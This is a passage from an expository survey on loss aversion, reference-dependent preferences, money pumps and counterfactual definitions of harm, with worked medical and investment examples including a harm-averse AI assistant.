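4. Choose the unit of utility so that the slope at the agent's current wealth is 1. The first 210 it wins is then worth at most 210, the next 210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … is 11, so no prize, however large, is worth more than 210 × 11 = 2,310.
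5. In the other direction, the slope grows by a factor of at least 1.1 for every 210 lost. Losing 1,680, which is eight times 210, costs at least 210 × (1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁷), or about 2,402.
6. Since 2,402 is more than 2,310, the agent refuses an even chance of losing 1,680 whatever the prize is.

So an agent that turns down the small bet at every level of wealth must also turn down an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning a billion. This bound is loose. Exponential utility, for example, has the same Arrow–Pratt measure at every level of wealth. An agent with this utility and just enough risk aversion to refuse the small bet also refuses any even chance of losing 770, however much it could win.

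The argument works even if the agent refuses the bet only over a limited range of wealth. Wakker uses a smaller bet, an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10. If someone refuses it at every level of wealth within a range of $2,100, an extra dollar at the top of the range is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it is worth at the bottom.

The conclusion does not apply to an agent with a single kink, because the agent does not satisfy the assumption. Suppose λ = 2 and r is 20,000. With wealth of exactly 20,000, the agent refuses the 100/110 bet but accepts an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning any amount above 3,360, which is not absurd. It refuses the 100/110 bet when its wealth is between 19,910 and 20,090, and accepts it otherwise.

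### The dispute over what the theorem refutes

Rabin concluded that expected utility cannot explain people's caution about small bets and that loss aversion can. Cox and Sadiraj object that his theorem refutes only one version of expected utility. The axioms don't specify what the outcomes are, so outcomes could be amounts of income instead of total wealth. They give an example of a utility function of income that is a straight line up to 1 and bends slightly above that. An agent with this function needs a prize of about 149 to risk losing 100, so it refuses the 100/110 bet however rich it is. Yet it accepts an even chance of losing 1,680 or winning 3,412.

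This function has no kink because its two parts meet with the same slope. The agent is cautious at every level of wealth because its income resets to zero at each choice.

Wakker considers that reference dependence under another name. He argues that the new idea in prospect theory is that the level of comparison can vary, not that people look at gains and losses. Suppose someone with 20,000 can have either 5,000 for certain or even odds of 4,900 and 5,110. She will end up with 25,000, 24,900 or 25,110, as if she already had 25,000 and were considering the even bet to lose 100 or win 110. An agent whose utility depends only on total wealth has to make the same choice in both situations. But an agent with λ = 2 and a reference point at its current wealth takes the gamble in the first situation, where every outcome is a gain, and refuses the bet in the second.

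Much of this disagreement is about the name "expected utility". Both sides accept that the theorem does not apply to agents who measure outcomes from their current wealth. In *Is There a Plausible Theory for Decision under Risk?*, Cox, Sadiraj and colleagues later said the same of theories with variable reference points in general. Wakker wants to reserve the name for agents whose choices depend only on final wealth, because he regards expected utility as a standard of rationality and reference dependence as irrational.

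Cox and Sadiraj construct a similar argument. Suppose someone prefers any sure amount x above 100 to even odds of x − 100 and x + 110. With a concave utility function, she must then prefer 6,000 for certain to even odds of 4,000 and any prize, however large. Loss aversion cannot prevent this result, because every outcome is a gain. Replacing the 100 with 75 creates the same problem for prospect theory with its usual decision weights. Wakker accepts the algebra but doubts that people have such preferences when x is large. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, a person stops refusing the 75/110 version once x reaches 175. Cox and Sadiraj left later experiments to test whether people refuse such gambles, so their argument shows what would follow if people did but does not by itself count against prospect theory.

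Decision weights could also explain the original refusals. Studies suggest that people give the better outcome of an even gamble a weight of about 0.42 instead of 0.5. Winning 110 then counts for about 46 and losing 100 for 58, so a person with no kink or curvature in their utility function refuses the bet at every level of wealth.

About twenty years after Rabin's paper, experimenters in Rotterdam tried to separate the two explanations by testing 77 students. Offered an even chance of winning 11 euros or losing 10, 88% refused. The experimenters also measured the probability of winning at which each student gave the gain and the loss equal decision weights. This probability averaged 0.52, and 87% still refused the bet when it was offered at their own probability. Decision weights therefore explained almost none of the caution about this bet.

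The experimenters then presented one choice in two ways. In one version, the students received a payment and chose whether to risk losing 10 euros for a chance to win 11. In the other, they received a smaller payment and chose between 10 euros for certain and a gamble on 21 euros or nothing. The possible final amounts were the same, but 78% declined the gamble in the first version and 62% in the second. No utility function of final wealth can produce that difference, though in a sample of this size it was only just statistically significant. A kink at the students' current wealth doesn't fully explain their choices either, since most of them still declined the gamble when they couldn't lose money. Some may have treated the sure 10 euros as their reference point, which would have made winning nothing feel like a loss.

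If people are cautious about small bets at most levels of wealth, a kink at a fixed amount cannot explain this caution. The agent with r = 20,000 accepts the 100/110 bet once it owns 25,000. To refuse the bet at that wealth too, without also refusing every large gamble, it would need a reference point that rises with its wealth to 25,000.

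## What happens when the reference point moves

Letting the reference point move with the agent's wealth has no effect on a choice between sure amounts of money. The kinked utility function rises with the amount of money wherever the reference point is, so the agent takes 300 euros over 200 even if it counts both as losses. Its choices can change only when there is risk, or when it has to give up one good to get another.

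### One bet or two

Suppose λ = 2.5 and the agent can take an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. Measured from its current wealth, one play is worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 2.5 × 100 = −25, so the agent refuses. Two plays produce a total of 400 with probability 1/4, 100 with probability 1/2 and −200 with probability 1/4. If the agent judges them together, they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so it accepts the pair. The pair is worth more because a win on one play often cancels a loss on the other before the agent weights the loss by λ. The agent refuses a single play if λ is above 2, a pair only if λ is above 3, and a set of three only if λ is above 5.

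If the agent can stop after the first play, its decision depends on when r resets. Suppose r stays at the agent's starting wealth until both plays are over. After winning 200, the agent can stop with a utility of 200 or play again for an even chance of 400 or 100, which averages 250, so it plays again. After losing 100, it can stop with a utility of −250 or play again for an even chance of 100 or −500, which averages −200, so it plays again. It can therefore plan to play twice and stick to the plan.

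Suppose r moves to the agent's new wealth after the first play. The second play then looks as bad as a single play did at the start, so the agent stops. If the agent foresees this, it refuses the first play because it knows it will play only once. Otherwise, it makes the first play intending to make a second, and ends up taking a single bet that it would have refused if offered alone.

The same effect might help explain why shares have returned so much more than debt. An investor who resets r with every monthly statement counts many losses that an investor who looks once in ten years never sees. Economists call this myopic loss aversion. Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, treat it as a form of narrow bracketing, or judging each decision separately.

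### Losing money for certain

Turning down two favourable bets may be no more than caution, but narrow bracketing can also leave an agent with less money whatever happens. Suppose an agent with λ = 2 makes two decisions on the same day and measures each from its current wealth:

1. It can pay 2.40 or face an even chance of winning or losing 10. The gamble has a utility of −5 and the payment −4.80, so it pays.
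2. It can have 9.90 for certain or even odds of 20 and nothing. Every outcome is a gain, so the gamble is worth its average of 10, and the agent gambles.

In total, the agent has even odds of gaining 17.60 or losing 2.40. The opposite choice both times would have given it even odds of gaining 19.90 or losing 0.10, which is 2.30 better either way. The agent paid 2.40 to get rid of one risk and then gave up 9.90 to take on another of the same size.

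Rabin and Weizsäcker proved that nearly every narrow bracketer can make this kind of mistake. If adding a fixed sum to every outcome of some gamble changes the agent's risk premium, there is a pair of independent choices in which the agent picks a dominated combination, meaning that another combination gives the same risk plus a sure sum. Among agents that maximise expected utility within each decision, only those with linear or exponential utility avoid this, because adding a fixed sum never changes their risk premiums. With a kinked utility function, the possible loss grows without limit as the stakes rise.

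People make the mistake too. Rabin and Weizsäcker adapted an example that Tversky and Kahneman devised in 1981. On one sheet, participants chose between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of £10, and between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10. Taking the sure gain and the risky loss is ten pence worse than taking the risky gain and the sure loss. With real money, 28% of participants chose the worse combination, and about 60% did when the amounts were a hundred times larger but hypothetical. When the experimenters listed all four combinations explicitly, nobody in the laboratory chose it, and only 6% of people in a survey did.

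Rabin and Weizsäcker estimate that people make about 89% of such decisions one at a time. They assume that everyone has the same utility function, so this estimate is less reliable than the comparison between the two presentations.

### Refusing to swap in either direction

A moving reference point can reverse a choice even when there is no risk. Suppose a mug is worth 10 to an agent, a bar of chocolate is worth 15, and λ = 2. If the agent owns the mug, swapping it for the chocolate brings a benefit of 15 and a harm of 10, which counts as 20, so the agent keeps the mug. If it owns the chocolate, the benefit of swapping is 10 and the harm counts as 30, so it keeps the chocolate. The agent swaps only for something worth more than λ times what it gives up. If r had stayed fixed at owning neither, the agent would have chosen the chocolate both times.

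Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, describe an experiment by Jack Knetsch. He randomly gave each person either a mug or a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later offered everyone a swap. People clearly preferred whichever item they had received.

To take money from the agent, someone would have to get it to accept a series of swaps that leaves it with what it started with, minus a fee. Its refusals can't be exploited this way, though they do make it miss out on improvements, as when the owner of the mug turns down something it values more.

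If the agent adds up benefits minus λ times harms across goods and λ is at least 1, it can never swap its way back to a bundle it has already owned. Every swap it accepts brings in more than λ times the value it gives up, counting any fee, so the total value of its possessions rises each time. If λ were 0.5, though, the agent would swap the mug for the chocolate (15 − 5 = 10) and then the chocolate for the mug (10 − 7.5 = 2.5), and would keep paying small fees to do so.

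Cycles become possible again if losing two units is less than twice as bad as losing one, as in prospect theory. In Munro and Sugden's example, an agent starts with one unit of one good and three of another, written (1, 3), and its reference point is always whatever it currently owns.

| Swap | Change in first good | Change in second good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) to (2, 2) | +12 | −10 | +2 |
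| (2, 2) to (3, 1) | +12 | −10 | +2 |
| (3, 1) to (1, 3) | −14 | +17 | +3 |

The agent accepts all three swaps and ends up where it began. It is loss averse throughout, since losing one unit of the first good would count as −13, while gaining one counts as 12. But because r resets, the agent gains two units of the first good in separate steps worth 24 in total, then gives up both at once for only 14.

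Munro and Sugden know of no evidence that people trade in circles like this. They also find that the flattening of losses doesn't help explain how people choose between goods, so they drop it and add an axiom that rules out cycles. Under this axiom, if a series of acceptable swaps leads from one bundle to another, the agent must not strictly prefer the first bundle once it owns the second. They argue that people's reluctance to give up what they have makes each step of a cycle harder to take, and they expect people in markets to learn not to have preferences that others can exploit.

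Under this axiom and some standard assumptions, an agent that keeps making worthwhile trades approaches a set of "reflexive optima", which are bundles it would keep if it already owned them. There can be more than one, so what the agent ends up with can depend on what it started with. Munro and Sugden prove that such preferences are possible and fit the experiments on swaps, but they do not derive the absence of cycles from loss aversion itself.

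### Money pumps and foresight

Philosophers use cycles of trades to argue that some preferences are irrational. The standard case in *Money-Pump Arguments* is an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small fee to trade B for A, which it could have kept for free.

One reply is that an agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid this by reasoning backwards. It would accept the last offer, so swapping C for B would leave it with A minus the fee. It prefers C to that, so it makes only the first trade, pays nothing and keeps C, which it prefers to A.

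Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, change the order of the offers to defeat this reply. The agent again starts with A, and the offers end as soon as it accepts one:

1. It can pay a small fee to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If it refuses, it can swap A for B.
3. If it refuses that too, it can swap A for C.

At the third offer, the agent would take C. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and A minus the fee, and the agent prefers A minus the fee. So it pays for A, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

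This argument assumes that the agent's preferences stay the same, but when the reference point moves, they change after each swap. From (1, 3), the agent in the table prefers (2, 2) to what it has, and prefers what it has to (3, 1) (13 − 18 = −5), so its preferences contain no cycle at that point. If it faced the three offers above, with A as (1, 3), B as (3, 1) and C as (2, 2), it would refuse the first two and accept the third without paying anything.

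No series of riskless offers can make such an agent pay to end up with its original bundle if it foresees the offers and its own reactions to them. Its reference point and preferences stay the same while it refuses. It can refuse every offer and keep the bundle for free, so it accepts an offer only if it expects to end up at least as well off, judged from that bundle. Getting the same bundle back minus a fee would leave it worse off.

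Foresight protects the agent only if the agent can predict how its preferences will change. Munro and Sugden cite evidence that people fail to predict this, and they assume in their own theory that traders ignore how today's trade will change tomorrow's preferences. A shortsighted agent with the preferences in the table would pay a fee at every step.

### When the reference point is an expectation

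Someone who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 may well count it as a loss, even if it is more than she earned before. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006), in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, therefore take r to be what the agent recently expected to get. For a single good such as money, the utility of an outcome w when the agent expected r is

u(w given r) = m(w) + μ(m(w) − m(r))

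Here m is the ordinary utility of the outcome, and μ adds something for a gain and subtracts something for a loss. In the simplest version, μ multiplies gains by η and losses by ηk, where η is the importance of gains and losses relative to m, and k is the loss-aversion coefficient. Because m also rises or falls, a unit of gain counts for 1 + η in total and a unit of loss for 1 + ηk. The harm weight is therefore

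λ = (1 + ηk)/(1 + η)

With η = 1 and k = 3, λ is 2.

If the agent expected a lottery, the reference point r is random. The agent compares the outcome it gets with every outcome in that lottery, weighted by probability. For example, if it expected even odds of $0 and $100, receiving $50 counts as a $50 gain relative to $0 and a $50 loss relative to $100, each weighted by one half.

Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), consider someone who has a 50% chance of having to pay $100 and can buy full insurance for $55. With η = 1, k = 3 and m equal to the amount of money, the expected utilities are as follows.

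| What the agent expected | Buy insurance | Take the risk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pay nothing | −220 | −200 | Take the risk |
| To pay $55 for insurance | −55 | −90 | Buy insurance |
| To face the risk | −115 | −100 | Take the risk |

If the agent expected to buy insurance, paying $55 is neither a gain nor a loss. If it takes the risk instead, it pays $50 on average, with a 50% chance of gaining $55 relative to what it expected and a 50% chance of losing $45. The loss counts three times, so the total is: −50 + 27.50 − 67.50 = −90. An agent that expected to face the risk finds it less bad, because it was already unsure of keeping part of the money it might lose. *An Endowment Effect for Risk* reports two experiments in which people's attitudes to risk changed in the same way when their reference point changed from a certain amount to a lottery.

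The last two rows of the table describe plans that the agent would carry out if it expected to. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the agent predicts its own behaviour correctly and adopts the best plan it will follow. Buying insurance yields −55 and taking the risk yields −100, so the agent buys insurance.

At a price of $80, whether the agent buys insurance depends on when it decides. If it can commit long in advance, its expectations have time to adjust to its choice, and it buys because −80 is better than −100. If it decides at the last minute, it doesn't buy. Even if it had expected to pay $80, taking the risk would be worth −40 rather than −80, because not having to pay would count as a large gain. The agent foresees this, so it expects the risk and ends up with −100.

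Without risk, loss aversion has no effect on the best plan, even when there are several goods. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth $1 to someone with λ = 2. At any price between 50 cents and $2, she buys the shoes if she expected to and doesn't otherwise. This is the same range, from 1/λ to λ, in which the agent above refuses to swap in either direction. But Kőszegi and Rabin prove that the best plan maximises m, so she plans to buy the shoes if they cost less than $1.

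### How expectations break the independence axiom

An agent with a fixed r satisfies independence. But when the agent commits itself in advance, each option brings its own reference point with it, and independence can fail. Suppose η = 1, m is the amount of money, and a lottery pays X with probability p and nothing otherwise:

1. The average payment is pX.
2. With probability p(1 − p), the agent wins when it is comparing the result with winning nothing, a gain of X.
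3. With the same probability, it wins nothing when it is comparing the result with winning, a loss that counts as kX.
4. The lottery's total value is therefore pX − (k − 1)p(1 − p)X.

If k = 1.5, a harm weight of only 1.25, $3,000 for certain is worth 3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 is worth 2,880. But a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth 468.75, and a 20% chance of $4,000 is worth 480. The agent takes the sure $3,000 in the first choice and the chance of $4,000 in the second, as most people did in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment. The sure amount is attractive because it carries no risk of disappointment, and it loses this advantage when it becomes a 25% chance.

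With a higher k, the agent can turn down a free chance to win money. If k = 3, a 10% chance of winning $100 is worth 10 − 18 = −8. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that this seems counterintuitive. They compare the agent to a prisoner who is worse off with a small chance of release because it makes staying in prison harder to bear. But they note that people may underestimate how much hope will add to their later disappointment, and so may accept the chance.

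Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) showed in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* that, with η = 1, the agent avoids dominated choices of this kind only if k is between 0 and 2, which means a harm weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Many economists who apply the theory set k at 2 or more.

Masatlioglu and Raymond's main theorem concerns two older theories of risk that do not use reference points. In rank-dependent utility, the agent replaces the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome with a decision weight. In quadratic utility, it assigns a number to every pair of outcomes and averages these numbers over all pairs. By the theorem, preferences fit both theories if and only if they fit Kőszegi and Rabin's model with advance commitment, a μ that is linear on each side of zero, and no dominated choices.

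The decision weight that corresponds to a probability p is

(2 − k)p + (k − 1)p²

With k = 1.5, an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.72, and 0.72 × 4,000 is again 2,880. An agent that fears disappointment therefore makes the same choices among lotteries as a pessimist who has no reference point and gives good outcomes too little weight. The formula makes the model easier to test, because researchers had already spent many years measuring decision weights. Much of that evidence counts against the model, which implies that people underweight every chance of a prize, including small ones.

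Kőszegi and Rabin's model has less in common with earlier theories of disappointment, such as Faruk Gul's, in which the agent compares each outcome with a single number instead of a whole lottery. Only agents that maximise ordinary expected utility fit both. If a loss-averse agent is indifferent between two lotteries, then in Gul's theory it is always indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model with advance commitment, it never prefers the coin toss and may dislike it.

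Tying r to expectations also does not fully avoid the problem that Rabin raised for concave utility functions of wealth. Masatlioglu and Raymond consider an agent whose m has falling absolute risk aversion and who, over a wide range of wealth, refuses the 100/110 bet whatever other gambles it already faces. This agent must also refuse a gamble with a 99.46% chance of winning almost 100,000 and a 0.54% chance of losing 20,000. Their assumption is stronger than Rabin's, which concerned only agents with no other gambles. The conclusion can also be avoided if μ flattens out for large gains and losses.

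Without advance commitment, an agent who chooses the best plan it will follow can make intransitive choices. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2014) point this out in the working paper that preceded their article, and add that this cannot happen with advance commitment.

In all these versions, the agent compares the outcome it gets with every outcome it might have expected, including those that would not actually have occurred. If a patient dies after taking a new drug, and the old drug would have saved half of all patients, the agent compares her death with both survival and death, giving each comparison half the weight. Kőszegi and Rabin contrast this with an earlier theory by Sugden, in which the agent compares each outcome only with what the reference lottery would have produced in the same circumstances. In that theory, the agent compares the patient's death only with what would have happened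 to her on the old drug.

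## Harm measured against what would otherwise have happened

Suppose two patients with the same prospects both die, but a drug killed one and the disease would have killed the other anyway. Both end up equally far below the baseline, whether it is a fixed reference point or an expected lottery, so neither baseline can distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened to her if her doctor had acted differently.

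### The comparative account of harm

On the counterfactual comparative account of harm, as Richens and colleagues state it, an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off on balance had the agent not performed it. They describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm, but it has well-known counterexamples. Suppose someone considers giving a friend a set of golf clubs but keeps them. The friend would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account keeping them is a harm. Most people would say the owner only failed to benefit the friend.

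Richens and colleagues deal with this by defining counterfactual harm as the amount by which an action leaves a person worse off than a default action would have. Whoever is measuring the harm has to specify the default. If the default is to keep the clubs, keeping them harms nobody. If the friend had already paid a shop for the clubs, the natural default is that the clerk hands them over, so refusing harms the friend.

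Statisticians describe such comparisons with potential outcomes, the outcomes one person would have under each available action. Let Y₀ be a patient's outcome without treatment and Y₁ her outcome with it, where 1 means survival and 0 means death. If Y₀ = 1 and Y₁ = 0, the treatment would kill her. Her doctor can observe only one of the two outcomes.

### Two treatments with the same survival rate

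Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee. Both treatments therefore have a survival rate of 80%. Out of every 100 patients:

| Without treatment | With treatment 1 | With treatment 2 |
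|---|---|---|
| 50 would survive | 50 survive | 40 survive, 10 die |
| 50 would die | 30 survive, 20 die | 40 survive, 10 die |

Treatment 1 saves 30 patients who would have died and kills nobody who would have lived, so its expected benefit is 0.3 and its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 saves 40 and kills 10 who would have lived, so its benefit is 0.4 and its harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, though they cite no data on this.

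A random baseline of the kind Kőszegi and Rabin use would not distinguish between the treatments. Each leaves 20% of patients dead, and comparing every death with a 50% chance of survival gives an expected loss of 0.1 for both. We find a difference only when we compare each death with what would have happened to the same patient without treatment.

The figures for treatment 2 assume that the allergy is equally common among patients who would survive untreated and patients who would not. If only patients who would die untreated had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody, and its survival rate would still be 80%.

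### The harm–benefit identity

Let d be the default action, a the action that the agent is considering, and U the utility of the person whom the action affects. The general formulas are

harm(a) = E[max(0, U(d, Y_d) − U(a, Y_a))]

benefit(a) = E[max(0, U(a, Y_a) − U(d, Y_d))]

where E stands for the probability-weighted average over the person's potential outcomes. The same method also gives the harm after the fact. If a patient dies on treatment 2, there is a 50% chance that she would have survived untreated, so the expected harm is 0.5. If she dies on treatment 1, it is 0. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies the harm formula to an AI system's own beliefs about its decisions, and proves that outsiders can partly infer from its behaviour how much harm it expects to cause.

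Harm and benefit are both differences in utility, so a harm weight λ on them has the same meaning on every permitted scale.

The identity between these quantities and expected utility, which is Richens and colleagues' Theorem 1, takes two steps to prove:

1. For one patient, benefit minus harm is U(a, Y_a) − U(d, Y_d), just as it was w − r with a single baseline.
2. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. Averaging over patients therefore gives benefit(a) − harm(a) = E[U(a, Y_a)] − E[U(d, Y_d)].

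The last step removes the connection between a patient's two potential outcomes. The right-hand side depends only on how many patients survive with the treatment and how many without it, which a trial can measure. Both treatments score 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, although one saves 30% of patients and kills none, while the other saves 40% and kills 10%. An agent that maximises the patients' expected utility is therefore indifferent to harm as such, and will always accept one more patient killed by a treatment in return for one more saved.

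### Penalising harm

To make an agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty from the person's utility. With the penalty written in terms of the harm weight λ, the harm-penalised utility is

V = U − (λ − 1) × harm

By the identity, the expected value of V is the expected utility of the default, plus benefit, minus λ times harm. The default's utility is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses the action with the highest benefit − λ × harm. If λ = 1, it maximises expected utility. If λ is below 1, it prefers the more harmful of two actions with equal expected utility.

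Treatment 1 scores 0.3 for any λ, and treatment 2 scores 0.4 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers treatment 1 whenever λ is above 1. Leaving patients untreated scores 0, so if treatment 1 were unavailable, the agent would use treatment 2 whenever λ was below 4.

Avoiding harm can lead to more deaths. Suppose an improved version of treatment 2 kills only 10% of patients and cures the rest. Its benefit is 0.45 and its harm is 0.05, so it scores 0.45 − 0.05λ. An agent with λ = 4 still chooses treatment 1, which scores 0.3 against 0.25 for treatment 2. As a result, 10 more patients in every 100 die, from the disease rather than from the treatment.

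A standard utility can produce the same choices as long as the disease and the treatments stay the same. With λ = 3, the original treatment 2 has an expected V of 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.6. A designer could score survival at 1, a death after treatment 2 at −1 and any other death at 0, which also gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. But the −1 is correct only while half of the people who die on treatment 2 would have lived without it. If the allergy became rarer among patients who would live without treatment 2 and more common among the rest, the designer would have to change the score, even if the survival rate stayed at 80%.

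### Can a standard objective avoid needless harm?

Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as high an expected utility and a lower expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful when treatment 1 is available. Three of their theorems concern agents that might choose such actions:

- **Theorem 2.** An agent that maximises expected harm-penalised utility with λ above 1 never takes a strictly harmful action, whatever the utility function, the environment and the default action.
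- **Theorem 3.** If an agent maximises the person's expected utility, there is some change in how outcomes depend on actions after which a strictly harmful action is among its best options.
- **Theorem 4.** The same is true if the agent maximises the expected value of any other score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome.

The last two theorems assume that the person's utility depends on the outcome as well as the action. Theorem 3 assumes that the best outcome under the default is better than the worst outcome under some other action, and that the best outcome under that action is better than the worst under the default. Theorem 4 assumes this for every pair among the default and two other actions. The assumption fails for a patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated, but few patients have that preference.

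Theorem 2 follows almost immediately from the definition. If another action had at least as high an expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher V, and the agent would have chosen it. Theorem 3 can be illustrated with a drug that has the same 50% survival rate as no treatment, but whose effect on a patient is unrelated to whether she would survive untreated. The drug saves 25% of all patients and kills another 25%, who would have lived without it. Its expected utility equals that of doing nothing, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason not to prescribe it.

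A simplified version of the argument for Theorem 4 uses two drugs, A and B, with the same 80% survival rate:

1. In one environment, A works like treatment 1 and B like treatment 2. In another environment, it is the other way round.
2. A standard score assigns a number to each combination of drug and outcome. The survival rates are the same in both environments, so each drug has the same average score in both.
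3. An agent that has to choose between the drugs therefore makes the same choice in both environments, and in one of them that choice is strictly harmful. If the scores are equal, nothing prevents it from choosing the harmful drug in either.

Retraining the agent after the change does not help, because the new survival data look exactly like the old. Human feedback could teach it to treat deaths on B as worse than deaths on A, but that weighting would be a mistake in the second environment.

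Richens and colleagues conclude that standard machine-learning methods cannot avoid harm robustly. The theorems support this fairly weakly, because they prove that some change would lead to needless harm, not that such a change is likely or that the harm would be large. An agent that maximises the person's expected utility can take a strictly harmful action only when two actions tie exactly, since otherwise it would choose the one with higher utility. The proof of Theorem 4 also limits the agent to two options and excludes the default. If the default is always available, a score that rewards only taking the default never leads to a strictly harmful action, but it never leads to any benefit either.

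Theorem 2 gives the harm-averse agent an advantage over the others by assuming that it knows the true causal model, and so knows whether it is in the environment where A is dangerous or the one where B is. It could not learn this from trial data, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is unlikely in complex settings. The theorems show that a standard score leaves out information that matters for harm, but an agent still needs a way to get that information.

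### Harm aversion is not risk aversion

Weighting harm more heavily made an agent risk averse when the reference point was fixed, but it can have the opposite effect when the baseline is counterfactual. In an example by Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

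| Action | Average return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 20 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,058 | 158 |
| Add 10 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Cancel | 80 | 0 | 31 | 51 |

An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

A variance-averse assistant maximises the average return minus c times the variance, where c measures its dislike of risk. If c is below 0.003125, it multiplies the investment by at least 1.6. If c is higher, it cancels. It never makes the trade that adds $10. At c = 0.003125, multiplying by 1.6 and cancelling are both worth 80, but the trade is worth only 110 − 31.25 = 78.75 because it keeps the variance of Alice's original investment. Since the returns follow a normal distribution, an expected-utility maximiser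 with exponential utility would make the same choices.

The assistant never makes the trade partly because it can cancel instead. It always prefers the trade to leaving the investment alone, and without the option to cancel, it would make the trade at c = 0.005. But its willingness to cancel does distinguish it from a harm-averse assistant. It gives up $20 of Alice's average return to remove a risk she chose to take, and she often ends up with less than she would have had.

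The harm-averse assistant never cancels. It multiplies the investment by 20 if λ is below about 12.9 and adds $10 if λ is higher. Even with λ = 10, it exposes Alice to very large losses, because the expected benefit of multiplying by 20 is about 13 times the expected harm. At higher values of λ, it stops increasing her risk but does nothing about the risk she already had, because if the market falls and she loses $100 on the original investment, that loss doesn't count as harm by the assistant.

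### Choosing a dose

Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model from a meta-analysis of trials. In this model, the average improvement in symptoms rises with the dose up to a point and then falls. Responses also vary more at higher doses, which raises the chance that a patient ends up worse off than with no drug.

The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With λ = 101 (an extra penalty of 100), the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. One lower dose has 90% less expected harm than the 19.3 mg dose and only 2% less effect, and another has 50% less harm and 0.2% less effect.

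These percentages describe small absolute changes. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, 19.3 mg improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average, and its expected harm is about 0.005 points. The 90% reduction in harm therefore prevents less than 0.005 points of harm and lowers the average improvement by about 0.2 points. An agent choosing between those two doses would take the lower one only if λ were above roughly 45. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate in medicine, where regulators require benefits to far exceed harms.

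The expected harm is so small partly because the model treats most of the random variation in a patient's symptoms as the same at every dose, so that variation cancels when we compare her outcome on the drug with her outcome without it. No trial can check this assumption, because it concerns pairs of potential outcomes.

### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a different baseline. They assume a default utility, a level of welfare that the person can reasonably expect. An action harms her if it meets two conditions:

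- her outcome has a lower utility than the default;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

Some cases of harm need a more elaborate notion of cause than "she would have been better off otherwise". Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Halpern's definition of causation lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we change others. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

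In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same authors measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(default utility, utility of the alternative) − actual utility)

and use whichever alternative makes this largest. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is 20%, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so that the default utility is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 in her wallet and tips all of it, she does not harm the waiter, because she had no better alternative. If she tips $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 causes no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter. In a country where nobody expects a tip, the default would be 0 and leaving nothing would be harmless.

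If some alternative would have reached the default utility, this harm is the shortfall below that fixed level, as it was with a fixed reference point. In the paper's example, a patient is used to a medicine that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure her completely, with a utility of 1, but kills her with probability p. If the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so minimising harm means choosing the medicine.

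Beckers and colleagues see this as a way to express the idea that one should not risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is certain. But an agent that only minimises harm refuses the surgery even if p is one in a million, because it gives no weight to improvements above the default, including a cure. It acts as if λ were infinite. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people may treat very small probabilities as zero, which would avoid the most extreme refusals. They also define benefit separately and allow a range of outcomes that are neither harms nor benefits. If guests at a child's birthday party are expected to bring a gift worth $15 to $20, a cheaper gift is a harm and a more expensive one is a benefit.

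### Which baseline is better?

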